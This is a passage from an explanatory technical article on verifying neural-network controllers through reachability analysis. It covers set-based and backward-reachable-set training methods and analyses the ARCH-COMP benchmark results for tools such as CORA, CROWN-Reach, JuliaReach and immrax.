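The quadrotor has 12 state variables. Its controller is a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons each, and it runs every 0.1 seconds. The three position coordinates and three velocity components each start between −0.4 and 0.4, and the angles and rotation rates start at zero. The altitude must settle between 0.94 and 1.06 m within 5 seconds.

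CORA verified this in 33 seconds, down from 215 seconds in 2024. CROWN-Reach also verified it, but had to divide the initial set into 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 1,024 boxes. This took almost an hour, even though it analysed the boxes in parallel.

Smaller boxes reduce the error in both the network and the plant, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables divided. Dividing each of d variables into k parts gives kᵈ boxes.

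| Variables divided | Two parts each | Eight parts each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 4,096 |
| 6 | 64 | 262,144 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ |

Only six of the quadrotor's variables are uncertain at the start. CROWN-Reach reduced the computation by leaving two of them undivided and splitting a third in half. Dividing each of the six into eight parts would have produced 256 times as many boxes and taken about ten days at the same rate.

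JuliaReach could not verify the full set. It succeeded when all six variables started between −0.004 and 0.004, a range 100 times narrower. Covering the full set would require 100⁶, or a trillion, boxes of that size, and verifying them one after another at 9.5 seconds each would take about 300,000 years. Larger boxes might also work, so fewer might be enough, but even with boxes ten times as wide, it would take a million to cover the set.

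The number of parts also depends on how precise the tool is. To verify the single pendulum, which has two state variables, NNV divided the initial set into 35 × 40 = 1,400 boxes in 2024. JuliaReach needed 12 boxes. NNV still finished in under eight minutes, but dividing a six-variable set as finely would require 1,400³, or about 2.7 billion, boxes. For systems like the quadrotor, a set that follows the network more closely can therefore save far more time than processing each box faster.

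Splitting the initial set also does little to limit the growth of the reachable sets caused by a disturbance that acts throughout the run, such as wind, because the analysis of every box must include the disturbance's full range.

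## Robot navigation: training a controller so that it can be verified

All the analyses so far take the controller as given and try to track its behavior more precisely. Engineers who train their own controller can also try to keep its reachable sets small. The navigation benchmark in the yearly competition tests how much this helps.

A robot has a position (x, y), a heading θ and a speed v, and follows

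dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = u₁, dv/dt = u₂,

where both commands lie between −1 and 1. It starts at rest with x and y between 2.9 and 3.1 and θ = 0, so it faces away from the goal. After 6 seconds x and y must both lie between −0.5 and 0.5. An obstacle covers the square from 1 to 2 in both coordinates, directly between start and goal. The controller runs every 0.2 seconds, or 30 times in all.

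The benchmark has two controllers of the same size, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and a tanh output. One comes from standard reinforcement learning and the other from set-based training, which passes sets through the network during training. Sasaki and colleagues report these results for 2026:

| Tool | Standard controller (s) | Initial set divided into | Set-trained controller (s) | Initial set divided into |
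|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 411.6 | Boxes from recursive splitting | 2.3 | Not divided |
| CROWN-Reach | 134.9 | 640 boxes | 22.5 | 25 boxes |
| JuliaReach | Not verified | – | 7.6 | Not divided |
| immrax | – | – | 32.6 | 225 boxes |

CORA ran about 180 times as fast on the set-trained controller, and CROWN-Reach ran six times as fast. The immrax result again applies to a controller that updates its commands continuously.

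### A loss for the whole output set

Ordinary training compares the network's output for one input with a target and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, replace the single input with a box of radius ε around it. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Write the box as a zonotope and pass it through the network, using the sloping band at unstable neurons.
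2. Compute a loss from the centre and generators of the output zonotope.
3. Differentiate the loss with respect to the centre and every generator.
4. Carry these derivatives back through the layers and update the weights.

The loss is

(1 − τ) E(t, c) + (τ/ε) F,

where E is an ordinary error between the target t and the centre c of the output set. F measures the size of the set. It is the square root of the sum of all squared generator entries, divided by the number of outputs. The setting τ, between 0 and 1, determines how much size counts against accuracy.

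The derivatives from step 3 also form a zonotope, so every point in the output set has its own gradient. For the size term, this gradient points away from the centre, so training moves against it and pulls every point inwards. Interval bound propagation (IBP), an older method, uses only the gradient of the worst output within its bounds.

Step 4 is harder than in ordinary training because the program also has to differentiate the slope and height of the band at each unstable neuron. Both depend on the bounds L and U, which depend on the weights of earlier layers.

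A single neuron shows how the two terms compete. Let its output be ReLU(x + b), with x between −1 and 1, so that ε = 1, and let training adjust only the bias b. For b between −1 and 1, the sloping band gives an output zonotope with

centre (1 + b)²/4 and generators (1 + b)/2 and (1 − b²)/4.

At b = 0 the centre is 0.25 and F is 0.56. Suppose the target is 0.5 and E is half the squared error. Per unit of b, E then changes by −0.125 and F by +0.45. With τ = 0.1, the loss changes by

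0.9 × (−0.125) + 0.1 × 0.45 = −0.07,

so training raises b and brings the centre closer to the target. With τ = 0.3 the same sum is +0.05, so training lowers b instead. If b fell all the way to −1, the neuron would be inactive for every input and the output set would be a single point.

### Results on image classifiers

Koller, Ladner and Althoff tested the method on six-layer image classifiers. In the table, "verified" is the share of test images for which a single zonotope pass proves that no allowed pixel change alters a correct label. TRADES trains on individual perturbed images, and SABR is a variant of IBP that uses smaller boxes.

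| Training method | Digits (MNIST): accuracy | Digits: verified | Objects (CIFAR-10): accuracy | Objects: verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 99.4% | 0% | 83.0% | 0% |
| IBP | 97.8% | 95.6% | 46.5% | 36.8% |
| SABR | 97.9% | 92.8% | 54.2% | 40.0% |
| Set-based | 98.8% | 95.9% | 63.9% | 37.8% |

The TRADES networks resist most attacks tried on them, but their output sets are too large for this quick proof. Set-based training kept more accuracy than the two interval methods and verified about as many images. It did much worse on TinyImageNet, a harder set of images, where it verified 0.02% of the images and SABR verified 3.7%.

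Increasing τ, the weight on size, does not always help. On the digits, raising τ from 0 to 0.1 increased the verified share from 89.4% to 94.0% but reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 97.6%. Raising it further to 0.3 lowered both.

### From labels to rewards

A controller has no list of correct commands to learn from, so *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) combines set-based training with an actor-critic method, which trains two networks together. The actor is the controller. The critic estimates the total future reward Q(x, u) of giving command u in state x, and ordinary training adjusts the actor to raise that estimate.

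In the set-based version, the program puts a box of radius ε around the current state and passes it through the actor, which gives a zonotope of commands. The simulated robot receives the centre of this zonotope plus some random noise for exploration. For a single command with centre c and generators g₁, …, gₚ, training then tries to increase

Q(x, c) − (η/ε) ln(2|g₁| + … + 2|gₚ|),

where η sets the weight of the size penalty. The sum inside the logarithm is the width of the command's range. Because of the logarithm, halving the width always brings the same benefit, so the pressure to shrink does not fade as the range gets narrower.

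A second version also passes sets through the critic and penalises the spread of its reward estimates. On the navigation task, ten rounds of training took 2.4 seconds with the standard method, 4.4 with sets in the actor only, and 12.4 with sets in both networks.

Wendl and colleagues could verify the set-trained controllers for perturbations up to nine times as large as they could for the other controllers. They also tried three methods that train against individual bad perturbations. The resulting controllers performed well under the kind of attack used in their training, but their guaranteed performance was no better than standard controllers'.

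The measure of guaranteed performance is a lower bound on the total reward, which CORA computes from the reachable sets. A wider computed set lowers this bound even if the robot's real motion stays the same. The measure therefore favours controllers that are easy to analyse, so a higher value does not necessarily mean better control.

The study also gives verification times for a standard and a set-trained navigation controller. NNV verified the set-trained one in 1,903 seconds and could not verify the standard one. The times for CORA and CROWN-Reach are within about 15% of those in the 2026 competition. The paper describes a slightly smaller network and a longer run than the competition report does, but the times are so similar that both reports may concern the same two controllers, in which case they are not independent evidence.

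### Why the set-trained controller is easier to verify

Set-based training makes the command less sensitive to the state, so reachability analysis loses less accuracy when it ignores the dependency between them. The one-dimensional loop from the opening section, x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5u(k), shows this effect when its controller is replaced with u = −gx. The table compares the true range after ten steps with the range from a program that pairs every state with every command.

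| Gain g | True range | Computed range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.001 | ±58 |
| 0.1 | ±0.6 | ±1.6 |

The weaker controller is far easier to analyse but has barely moved the state towards zero. JuliaReach loses this dependency in every control period, which may be why it can verify only the set-trained navigation controller.

A second explanation is that fewer neurons are unstable. A smaller range of inputs to a neuron is less likely to include zero, and a stable neuron adds no generator or approximation error. Training for stable neurons predates set-based training. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) trained networks to have more stable neurons so that exact verifiers would have fewer cases to check. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) treats the number of unstable neurons as a main influence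 on how well training with convex enclosures works.

Stability can limit what the network is able to learn. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) found that IBP tends to make neurons permanently inactive, because inactive neurons have the tightest bounds. The size term in the single-neuron example also pushes b toward making the neuron inactive. A neuron that always outputs zero contributes nothing, so a network with many of them behaves like a smaller one.

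Sasaki and colleagues report times and splits for the two navigation controllers but not the number of unstable neurons, so the second explanation is still untested for these controllers.

The evidence on sensitivity is mixed. Koller and colleagues compared the digit classifiers' output set sizes and Lipschitz constants.

| Training method | Size of output set | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
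| TRADES | 276 | 9.7 × 10⁷ |
| IBP | 4.8 | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| SABR | 5.3 | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Set-based | 1.9 | 3.5 × 10¹² |

Set-based training gave the smallest sets. TRADES gave by far the smallest constant, but the quick method could not verify any images for the TRADES network. The constants are probably very loose upper bounds, because they are so large. Even so, the comparison shows that a low value on a general measure of sensitivity does not make a network easy to verify. Verification with a zonotope tool depends on how large the zonotopes become on the inputs being checked.

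### The cost in control performance

The gain example suggests that a controller trained this way will be cautious, and Wendl and colleagues observed this on a quadrotor that moves only up and down. The controller trained with sets in the actor alone was the most robust to large perturbations, but it flew more slowly and reached its target height later than the others. With small perturbations or none, such controllers can perform worse than standard ones. Adding the critic's penalty recovered some of this performance but made the controller somewhat less robust.

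The drawbacks of set-based training vary by task. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the worst runs of the set-trained controllers scored better than those of the comparison controllers, even without noise. This result comes only from simulation because no existing tool can compute reachable sets for Hopper. Training took almost eight times as long as with the standard method.

On the navigation benchmark, both controllers avoid the obstacle and reach the goal in time, so the set-trained one is good enough for this specification. The specification does not cover path length or smoothness of motion, so a proof that a controller meets it does not measure them.

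### What one pair of controllers can show

The two networks have the same size and task, and each tool ran on the same hardware for both. The large difference in time therefore comes from the trained weights and the settings each tool needed for them. This shows that a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify.

The benchmark does not show how large the gain usually is. Reinforcement learning starts from random weights, so two runs of the same method can produce controllers that take different routes. If the set-trained robot happens to pass the obstacle at a greater distance, its proof can succeed with larger sets for that reason alone. Separating the effect of training from luck would require several controllers from each method. The benchmark also lacks a controller trained with a simpler method, such as a penalty on large weights or abrupt command changes, which might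 achieve part of the same gain.

The factor of 180 is also partly specific to CORA. It comes from comparing a run without splitting to one with recursive splitting, and a small loss of precision can make splitting necessary. CORA's developers designed the training method and built it with CORA's zonotopes, so one might expect CORA to benefit most. But CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use other sets for the plant and also benefited, which suggests that the controller itself is easier to analyse.

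Set-based training shrinks the command set around the states that the robot visits in training, but it does not prove that the closed loop is safe, so verification is still needed. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2026) extends the approach to barrier certificates, functions that prove safety by separating the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones.

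### Training from backward reachable sets

The size penalty contains no information about the obstacle's location. Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, give the network that information by computing safe sets before training.

The program first plans a path to the target with a standard planning algorithm. It then works backwards from the target, computing a zonotope around each point of the path. From every state in one zonotope, some allowed command leads into the next, whatever the disturbance. These zonotopes are inner sets, like the ones FABRIC uses to prove that a system reaches a goal. To keep them valid for a nonlinear plant, the program linearises the plant along the path and treats the linearisation error as an extra disturbance.

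The sets show that a suitable command exists, and the network has to learn it. For each time step, the researchers train separate network weights. They sample 100 states from the zonotope, 60 of them near its boundary, and train on 70 of the 100. To compute the loss, they shrink the next zonotope to leave room for the disturbance, then express the next state in terms of its generators. If all the generator coefficients lie between −1 and 1, the next state is inside the shrunken zonotope. Coefficients outside that range incur an extra penalty that grows exponentially.

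The network only corrects the planned command. Its structure makes the correction zero when the car is exactly on the path, and a final step clips the command to the allowed range.

The test used a simple car with three state variables, three obstacles and a time step of 0.05 seconds. Training took seven to nine minutes for each of three starting points. In 1,000 simulated runs per starting point, the car always avoided the obstacles and reached the target, even with disturbances up to three times the stated bounds. It also succeeded in every run when the researchers enlarged one of the initial zonotopes by 10%, 20% and 30%.

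From these runs, Xu and colleagues derive a guarantee that a new run succeeds with probability at least 99.9%. This probability is an average over the random choice of both the test runs and the new run. For a particular controller, 1,000 runs without a failure give 95% confidence that it fails in at most 0.3% of runs. Both figures assume that starting states and disturbances follow the same distribution as in the tests.

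The controller has no formal proof of safety, because training used only samples from each zonotope. Xu and colleagues consider reachability tools impractical for this many time steps, but their backward sets could make the proof easier than usual. A tool could pass each zonotope through the network and the plant once and check that the result lies inside the next zonotope. Every check would start from a set computed in advance, so the over-approximation error would not build up from step to step.

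## Twelve benchmarks, four tools: the yearly competition

Cruise control, TORA, the docking spacecraft and the navigation robot come from one set of twelve benchmarks. Teams that develop verification tools test their tools on these benchmarks for a yearly workshop, Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems (ARCH), which has had a category for neural network controllers since 2019. The four tools in 2026 were CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax.

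The competition is friendly, and its organisers do not rank the tools. The teams choose the benchmarks in an online forum and write the yearly report together, so each tool's own developers describe its results. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that agreeing on the benchmarks required compromises, which may favour some tools.

Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues introduced shared hardware in *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (2023). Each team now submits its tool as a Docker image, which packages the program with everything it needs to run, and all the tools run on one 64-core server. Before that, teams measured running times on their own computers.

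The teams still choose their own settings for every benchmark. JuliaReach's developers, for example, set the error tolerance of the plant analysis to 10⁻⁹ for the pendulums and 0.5 for docking, and divide the initial set into between 1 and 240 boxes. The published times cover the final run but not the search for good settings. In *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024) proposed an extra comparison on unseen benchmarks, with no tuning allowed. The next two editions reused the same twelve benchmarks instead.

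### Participation since 2019

| Year | Benchmarks | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5 | NNV, Sherlock, Verisig |
| 2020 | 7 | NNV, OVERT, ReachNN*, VenMAS |
| 2021 | 7 | JuliaReach, NNV, Verisig |
| 2022 | 10 | CORA, JuliaReach, NNV, POLAR |
| 2023 | 10 | CORA, JuliaReach, NNV |
| 2024 | 12 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, GoTube, JuliaReach, NNV |
| 2025 | 12 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach, NNV |
| 2026 | 12 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach |

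The early tools used very different methods. Verisig, which took part in the first edition (*ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*, 2019), turns the network into differential equations. This works because the sigmoid solves a quadratic differential equation, s′ = s(1 − s) (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report*, 2021). A program built to analyse plants without neural networks can then analyse the network and the plant together.

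In 2019 the three tools verified fewer than two benchmarks each on average. By 2023 the tools had verified or falsified 78% of all instances, up from 60% in 2021. An instance is a benchmark with one particular controller, specification or starting condition. Progress has since slowed. None of the four current tools' verdicts changed between 2025 and 2026, although JuliaReach became much faster on several benchmarks.

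### NNV's last results

NNV took part in every edition until 2025. Three of the 2026 report's authors work at Vanderbilt University, where NNV comes from, but the report gives no reason for NNV's absence. NNV3, which came out that year, therefore has no competition results.

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists nine instances that NNV verified and six that it falsified. NNV returned "unknown" for eight others: the unicycle, the quadrotor, attitude control, docking, cart-pole, the standard navigation controller and both double pendulums. The report attributes these results to over-approximation.

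NNV often compensates for over-approximation by splitting the initial set. It used 768 boxes for TORA's tanh controller, which JuliaReach verified without splitting. On TORA's ReLU controller, however, NNV took 25 seconds in 2025, while JuliaReach took 232 seconds on the same server.

NNV had also become much faster. Its time for TORA's sigmoid controller fell from 4,074 seconds in 2023 to 410 in 2024 and 118 in 2025. Its time for the set-trained navigation controller fell from 1,903 seconds to 405 in one year.

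### The 2026 verdicts

In the table, V means verified, F falsified and U unknown. A dash means the team listed no result. The last column gives NNV's 2025 verdicts for the same benchmarks.

| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax | NNV (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | V | V | V | V | V |
| TORA, ReLU | V | V | V | – | V |
| TORA, tanh | V | V | V | V | V |
| TORA, sigmoid | V | V | V | V | V |
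| Unicycle | V | V | V | – | U |
| Single pendulum | V | V | V | F | V |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | U | V | V | – | U |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | F | F | F | – | U |
| Airplane | F | F | F | – | F |
| Attitude control | V | V | V | F (text: V) | U |
| Quadrotor | V | V | U | – | U |
| Docking | U | – | U | – | U |
| Navigation, standard | V | V | – | – | U |
| Navigation, set-trained | V | V | V | V | V |
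| Cart-pole | V (smaller set) | U | – | – | U |
| VerticalCAS, middle acceleration (4) | 2 V, 2 F | 2 V, 2 F | 2 V, 2 F | – | 2 V, 2 F |
| VerticalCAS, worst acceleration (4) | 1 V, 3 F | 1 V, 3 F | – | – | 1 V, 3 F |
| **Total** | 14 V, 7 F, 2 U | 14 V, 7 F, 1 U | 11 V, 4 F, 2 U | 4 V, 2 F | 9 V, 6 F, 8 U |

The totals are not a ranking, partly because the teams entered different numbers of instances. CORA has results for all 23, CROWN-Reach for 22, JuliaReach for 17 and immrax for six. JuliaReach cannot verify the standard navigation controller, but its developers left that instance out of their table instead of listing it as unknown.

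VerticalCAS accounts for eight instances and five of CORA's seven falsified verdicts. It has a discrete-time plant with several networks, a combination that neither CORA nor JuliaReach supports, so their developers wrote separate programs for it.

The teams also count partial successes differently. CORA's developers list cart-pole as verified, although the proof covers only a smaller initial set. JuliaReach has similar proofs for docking and the quadrotor, but its developers list both as unknown. JuliaReach would have 13 verified instances and no unknown ones under CORA's convention, while CORA would have 13 verified and three unknown under JuliaReach's convention.

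The agreement between tools is more informative than the totals. The verdicts from CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach never conflict, and at least two of these tools return the same definite verdict on 21 of the 23 instances, all except docking and cart-pole. A programming error in one tool is therefore unlikely to explain most of these verdicts.

### Linear bounds and Taylor models

CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, is the main rival to star and zonotope methods in this competition. It encloses each unstable neuron between two straight lines, then substitutes these lines through the network from the output back to the inputs. This gives a lower and an upper linear bound on the command, as in the cruise-control case.

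In the two-neuron network worked by hand, the upper line for each neuron is 0.5z + 1. The lower line can be λz for any λ between 0 and 1. Adding the two neurons gives

2λx₁ ≤ u ≤ x₁ + 2.

The best value of λ depends on what the program needs to bound. For the plant used earlier, whose next state is x₁ − 0.5u, the results are:

| Lower slope λ | Range of u | Range of x₁ − 0.5u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 3] | [−1.5, 1] |
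| 0.5 | [−1, 3] | [−1.5, 0.5] |
| 1 | [−2, 3] | [−1.5, 0] |

The slope that gives the widest range of commands gives the tightest range for the next state, because more of x₁ cancels. CROWN-Reach can use α-CROWN, which optimises such slopes. According to Sasaki and colleagues, a paper detailing CROWN-Reach is still in preparation.

The plant's Taylor models have only one polynomial for each variable, so they cannot exactly represent two lines with different slopes. If the program used the line halfway between the two and an interval wide enough to cover the largest gap, slopes of 0.5 and 1 would both give [−1.5, 0.5], the same as an ordinary zonotope.

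In *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2022) describe a related tool, POLAR, which passes Taylor models through the network. They distinguish a functional over-approximation, which bounds the current state as a function of the initial state, from one that bounds only the range of states. Labelled zonotopes and stars with shared weights also keep this dependence on the initial state, unless the program replaces them with a new box.

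| Tool | What it keeps | Where it loses precision |
|---|---|---|
| NNV | Exact link between state and command inside a ReLU network | Replacing stars with boxes for a nonlinear plant |
| CORA | Linear and curved links, with separate weights for the neurons' errors | Merging small generators into a box |
| CROWN-Reach | Linear link between state and command | Curved part of that link, which goes into the error |
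| JuliaReach | Links among the state variables | Link between state and command |

These differences help explain the results on the "less robust" double pendulum. CROWN-Reach verified it in 67 seconds with 225 boxes, and JuliaReach in 825 seconds with 72. CORA stopped after 5.6 seconds with an unknown verdict. CORA can also split, as it did for the standard navigation controller, so this verdict may be due more to its settings than to its type of set.

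immrax takes another route. It builds a larger system of equations, called an embedding system, whose variables are the bounds of the reachable set. For the plant dx/dt = −x + w, with a disturbance w between −0.1 and 0.1, the lower bound l and the upper bound h follow

dl/dt = −l − 0.1, dh/dt = −h + 0.1.

One simulation of these two equations bounds every trajectory of the plant, which is why immrax took less than a second on five of its six instances. It used intervals for cruise control and polytopes for the others.

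### Proving that the airplane fails

CORA and JuliaReach falsify a specification by enclosing a single trajectory in reachable sets instead of relying on an ordinary simulation. If the whole set lies outside the allowed region at some moment, the true trajectory must be outside too. A set that is only partly outside does not prove a violation. The sets usually stay small because the starting state has no uncertainty.

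CROWN-Reach's developers report falsifying instances by simulation and do not mention such an enclosure. CORA and JuliaReach confirm its verdicts on the airplane and double pendulum benchmarks.

The airplane benchmark has 12 state variables, and its network sets three forces and three turning moments every 0.1 seconds. The three velocity components and three angles each start between 0 and 1, and the other variables start at zero. The sideways position and the angles must stay between −1 and 1 for 2 seconds. When JuliaReach starts with all six velocity components and angles at 1, the airplane breaks the position limit within seven control periods.

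At this corner, the airplane's initial sideways speed is 1.27 units per second, so with no control force it would cross the limit after 0.79 seconds. Gravity acts vertically in the equations, so only the network's forces can change the sideways speed. Since the airplane is already outside after 0.7 seconds, those forces must push it further off course. A steady braking force of about 0.8 times the airplane's weight would have kept it inside.

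The angles also start at their limit, so any increase breaks the specification at once. In 2023, when the position limit was only 0.5, JuliaReach found an immediate violation in one angle. Its developers ignored that violation to get a less trivial result.

The falsified verdict therefore applies to an extreme starting state. It does not show how much of the initial set leads to a violation.

The double pendulum benchmark sets different limits for its two controllers, so their verdicts are not directly comparable. The "more robust" controller must keep all four state variables between −1.5 and 1.5, while the "less robust" one may use the range from −1.7 to 2. All three tools falsified the "more robust" controller, and two of them verified the "less robust" one.

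### A pendulum that passes only with sample-and-hold

The single pendulum shows how much a verdict can depend on the model of the loop. Its angle θ from upright follows

d²θ/dt² = 2 sin θ + 8T,

where T is the torque that the network sets every 0.05 seconds. The angle starts between 1 and 1.175 radians and the angular velocity between 0 and 0.2 radians per second. From 0.5 to 1 second, the angle must lie between 0 and 1.

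The tools that model sample-and-hold verified the pendulum property, but immrax falsified it under continuous feedback. In its simulation from the highest starting angle and velocity, the pendulum's angle is still above 1 radian after half a second.

A simpler system shows how sampling can help. The plant is dx/dt = u, the controller is u = −x, and x starts at 1 and must be at most 0.6 after 0.5 seconds. With continuous feedback, x falls only to e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.607, which is too high. With a control period of 0.05 seconds, x falls by 5% per period and reaches 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599, which meets the requirement. The held command is slightly stronger because it is computed from an earlier, larger value of x. The same effect may explain the pendulum result, since a network that reduces its command as the pendulum rises would reduce it slightly later under sample-and-hold.

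Sampling can also make a system unstable. With a control period of 2.5 seconds, the sampled version of this example multiplies x by −1.5 at every step, while continuous feedback still brings x to zero.

The pendulum's result is also sensitive to the initial set. In 2023 the starting angle could be as high as 1.2 radians, and all three participating tools falsified the specification. Reducing the largest starting angle by 1.4 degrees changed the result.

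### The attitude-control entry

In the attitude control benchmark, a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons turns a rigid body by setting three torques every 0.1 seconds. The body has six state variables, each uncertain by 0.01 at the start, and its state must stay out of an unsafe box for 3 seconds. CROWN-Reach verified this in 3.2 seconds, CORA in 5.2 and JuliaReach in 7.2.

immrax's result is unclear. Its table lists the instance as falsified, but the accompanying text describes it as verified with polytopes. The 2025 report contains the same contradiction, and its closing section adds that immrax found a counterexample. The text mentions no violating simulation for attitude control, although it does for the single pendulum, so the table entry could be a mistake. If it is, immrax has five verified instances and one falsified.

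The benchmark's description may have added to the confusion. It first states that the body should not reach the unsafe box, then says the goal is to show that this specification "does not hold".

### Rounding errors

Rounding can make a program unsound even when its method is sound, as the two-neuron case showed. In double precision, for example, 1 + 10⁻¹⁷ rounds to 1, so a program could wrongly conclude that this value satisfies an upper limit of 1. DeepZ addresses this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, which is called outward rounding.

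The competition reports contain little information about how the tools handle rounding:

| Tool | What the reports state |
|---|---|
| JuliaReach | Interval arithmetic for the plant; nothing specific about rounding in the network analysis |
| CORA | No statement on outward rounding, although the 2025 report cites a paper on CORA's interval arithmetic |
| CROWN-Reach | Network bounds can run on a GPU; no statement on rounding |
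| immrax | Runs in JAX, a numerical library for Python; no statement on rounding or on the integration error of its embedding system |
| NNV | No statement on rounding |

NNV also depends on linear programs, and common solvers accept answers that violate a constraint by up to a small tolerance. That tolerance is usually much larger than a single rounding error.

Rounding probably did not change any of the 2026 verdicts. GPU programs often use single precision, which represents numbers near 100 in steps of about 0.000008. Even the very tight docking specification has an initial margin of 0.007 m/s, almost a thousand times as large. But errors can build up over many operations, so the small step size does not prove that rounding had no effect on the verdicts. The physical controller also rounds, possibly differently from the network in the analysis.

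### Small networks and hand-copied benchmarks

None of the competition's controllers has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The image classifier that DeepZ analysed was far larger, but each set had to pass through it only once. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the repeated interaction between network and plant causes much of the difficulty in analysing a control loop.

The airplane benchmark has the most inputs, 12, and the most outputs, six. The results therefore give little evidence about controllers that read camera images directly.

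The competition also has no common file format for a complete control loop. Teams receive the network in ONNX, a standard exchange format, or in other formats, the plant as MATLAB code or similar, and the specification as plain text. In 2024 Manzanas Lopez and colleagues noted that even ONNX files caused trouble, because some programs did not support the input and output transformations in the docking network.

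People who translate a benchmark by hand can interpret it differently. The unicycle's equations include a small disturbance with known bounds. JuliaReach's developers model it as a constant with an unknown value, so their proof does not cover a disturbance that changes over time.

The descriptions also contain errors. In VerticalCAS, the time until the aircraft meet should fall by one second per step. The 2021 report has the correct equation, but the equation in the 2022, 2023 and 2026 reports adds a second instead. Those three reports also give advisories such as "climb at least 1500 ft/s", which is faster than sound, so the unit must be feet per minute. CORA's plots show the time falling, so its developers evidently did not follow the printed equation. The organisers suggest a shared, machine-readable file that includes the control period, the specification and the connection between network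 and plant, which would let every tool start from the same model.
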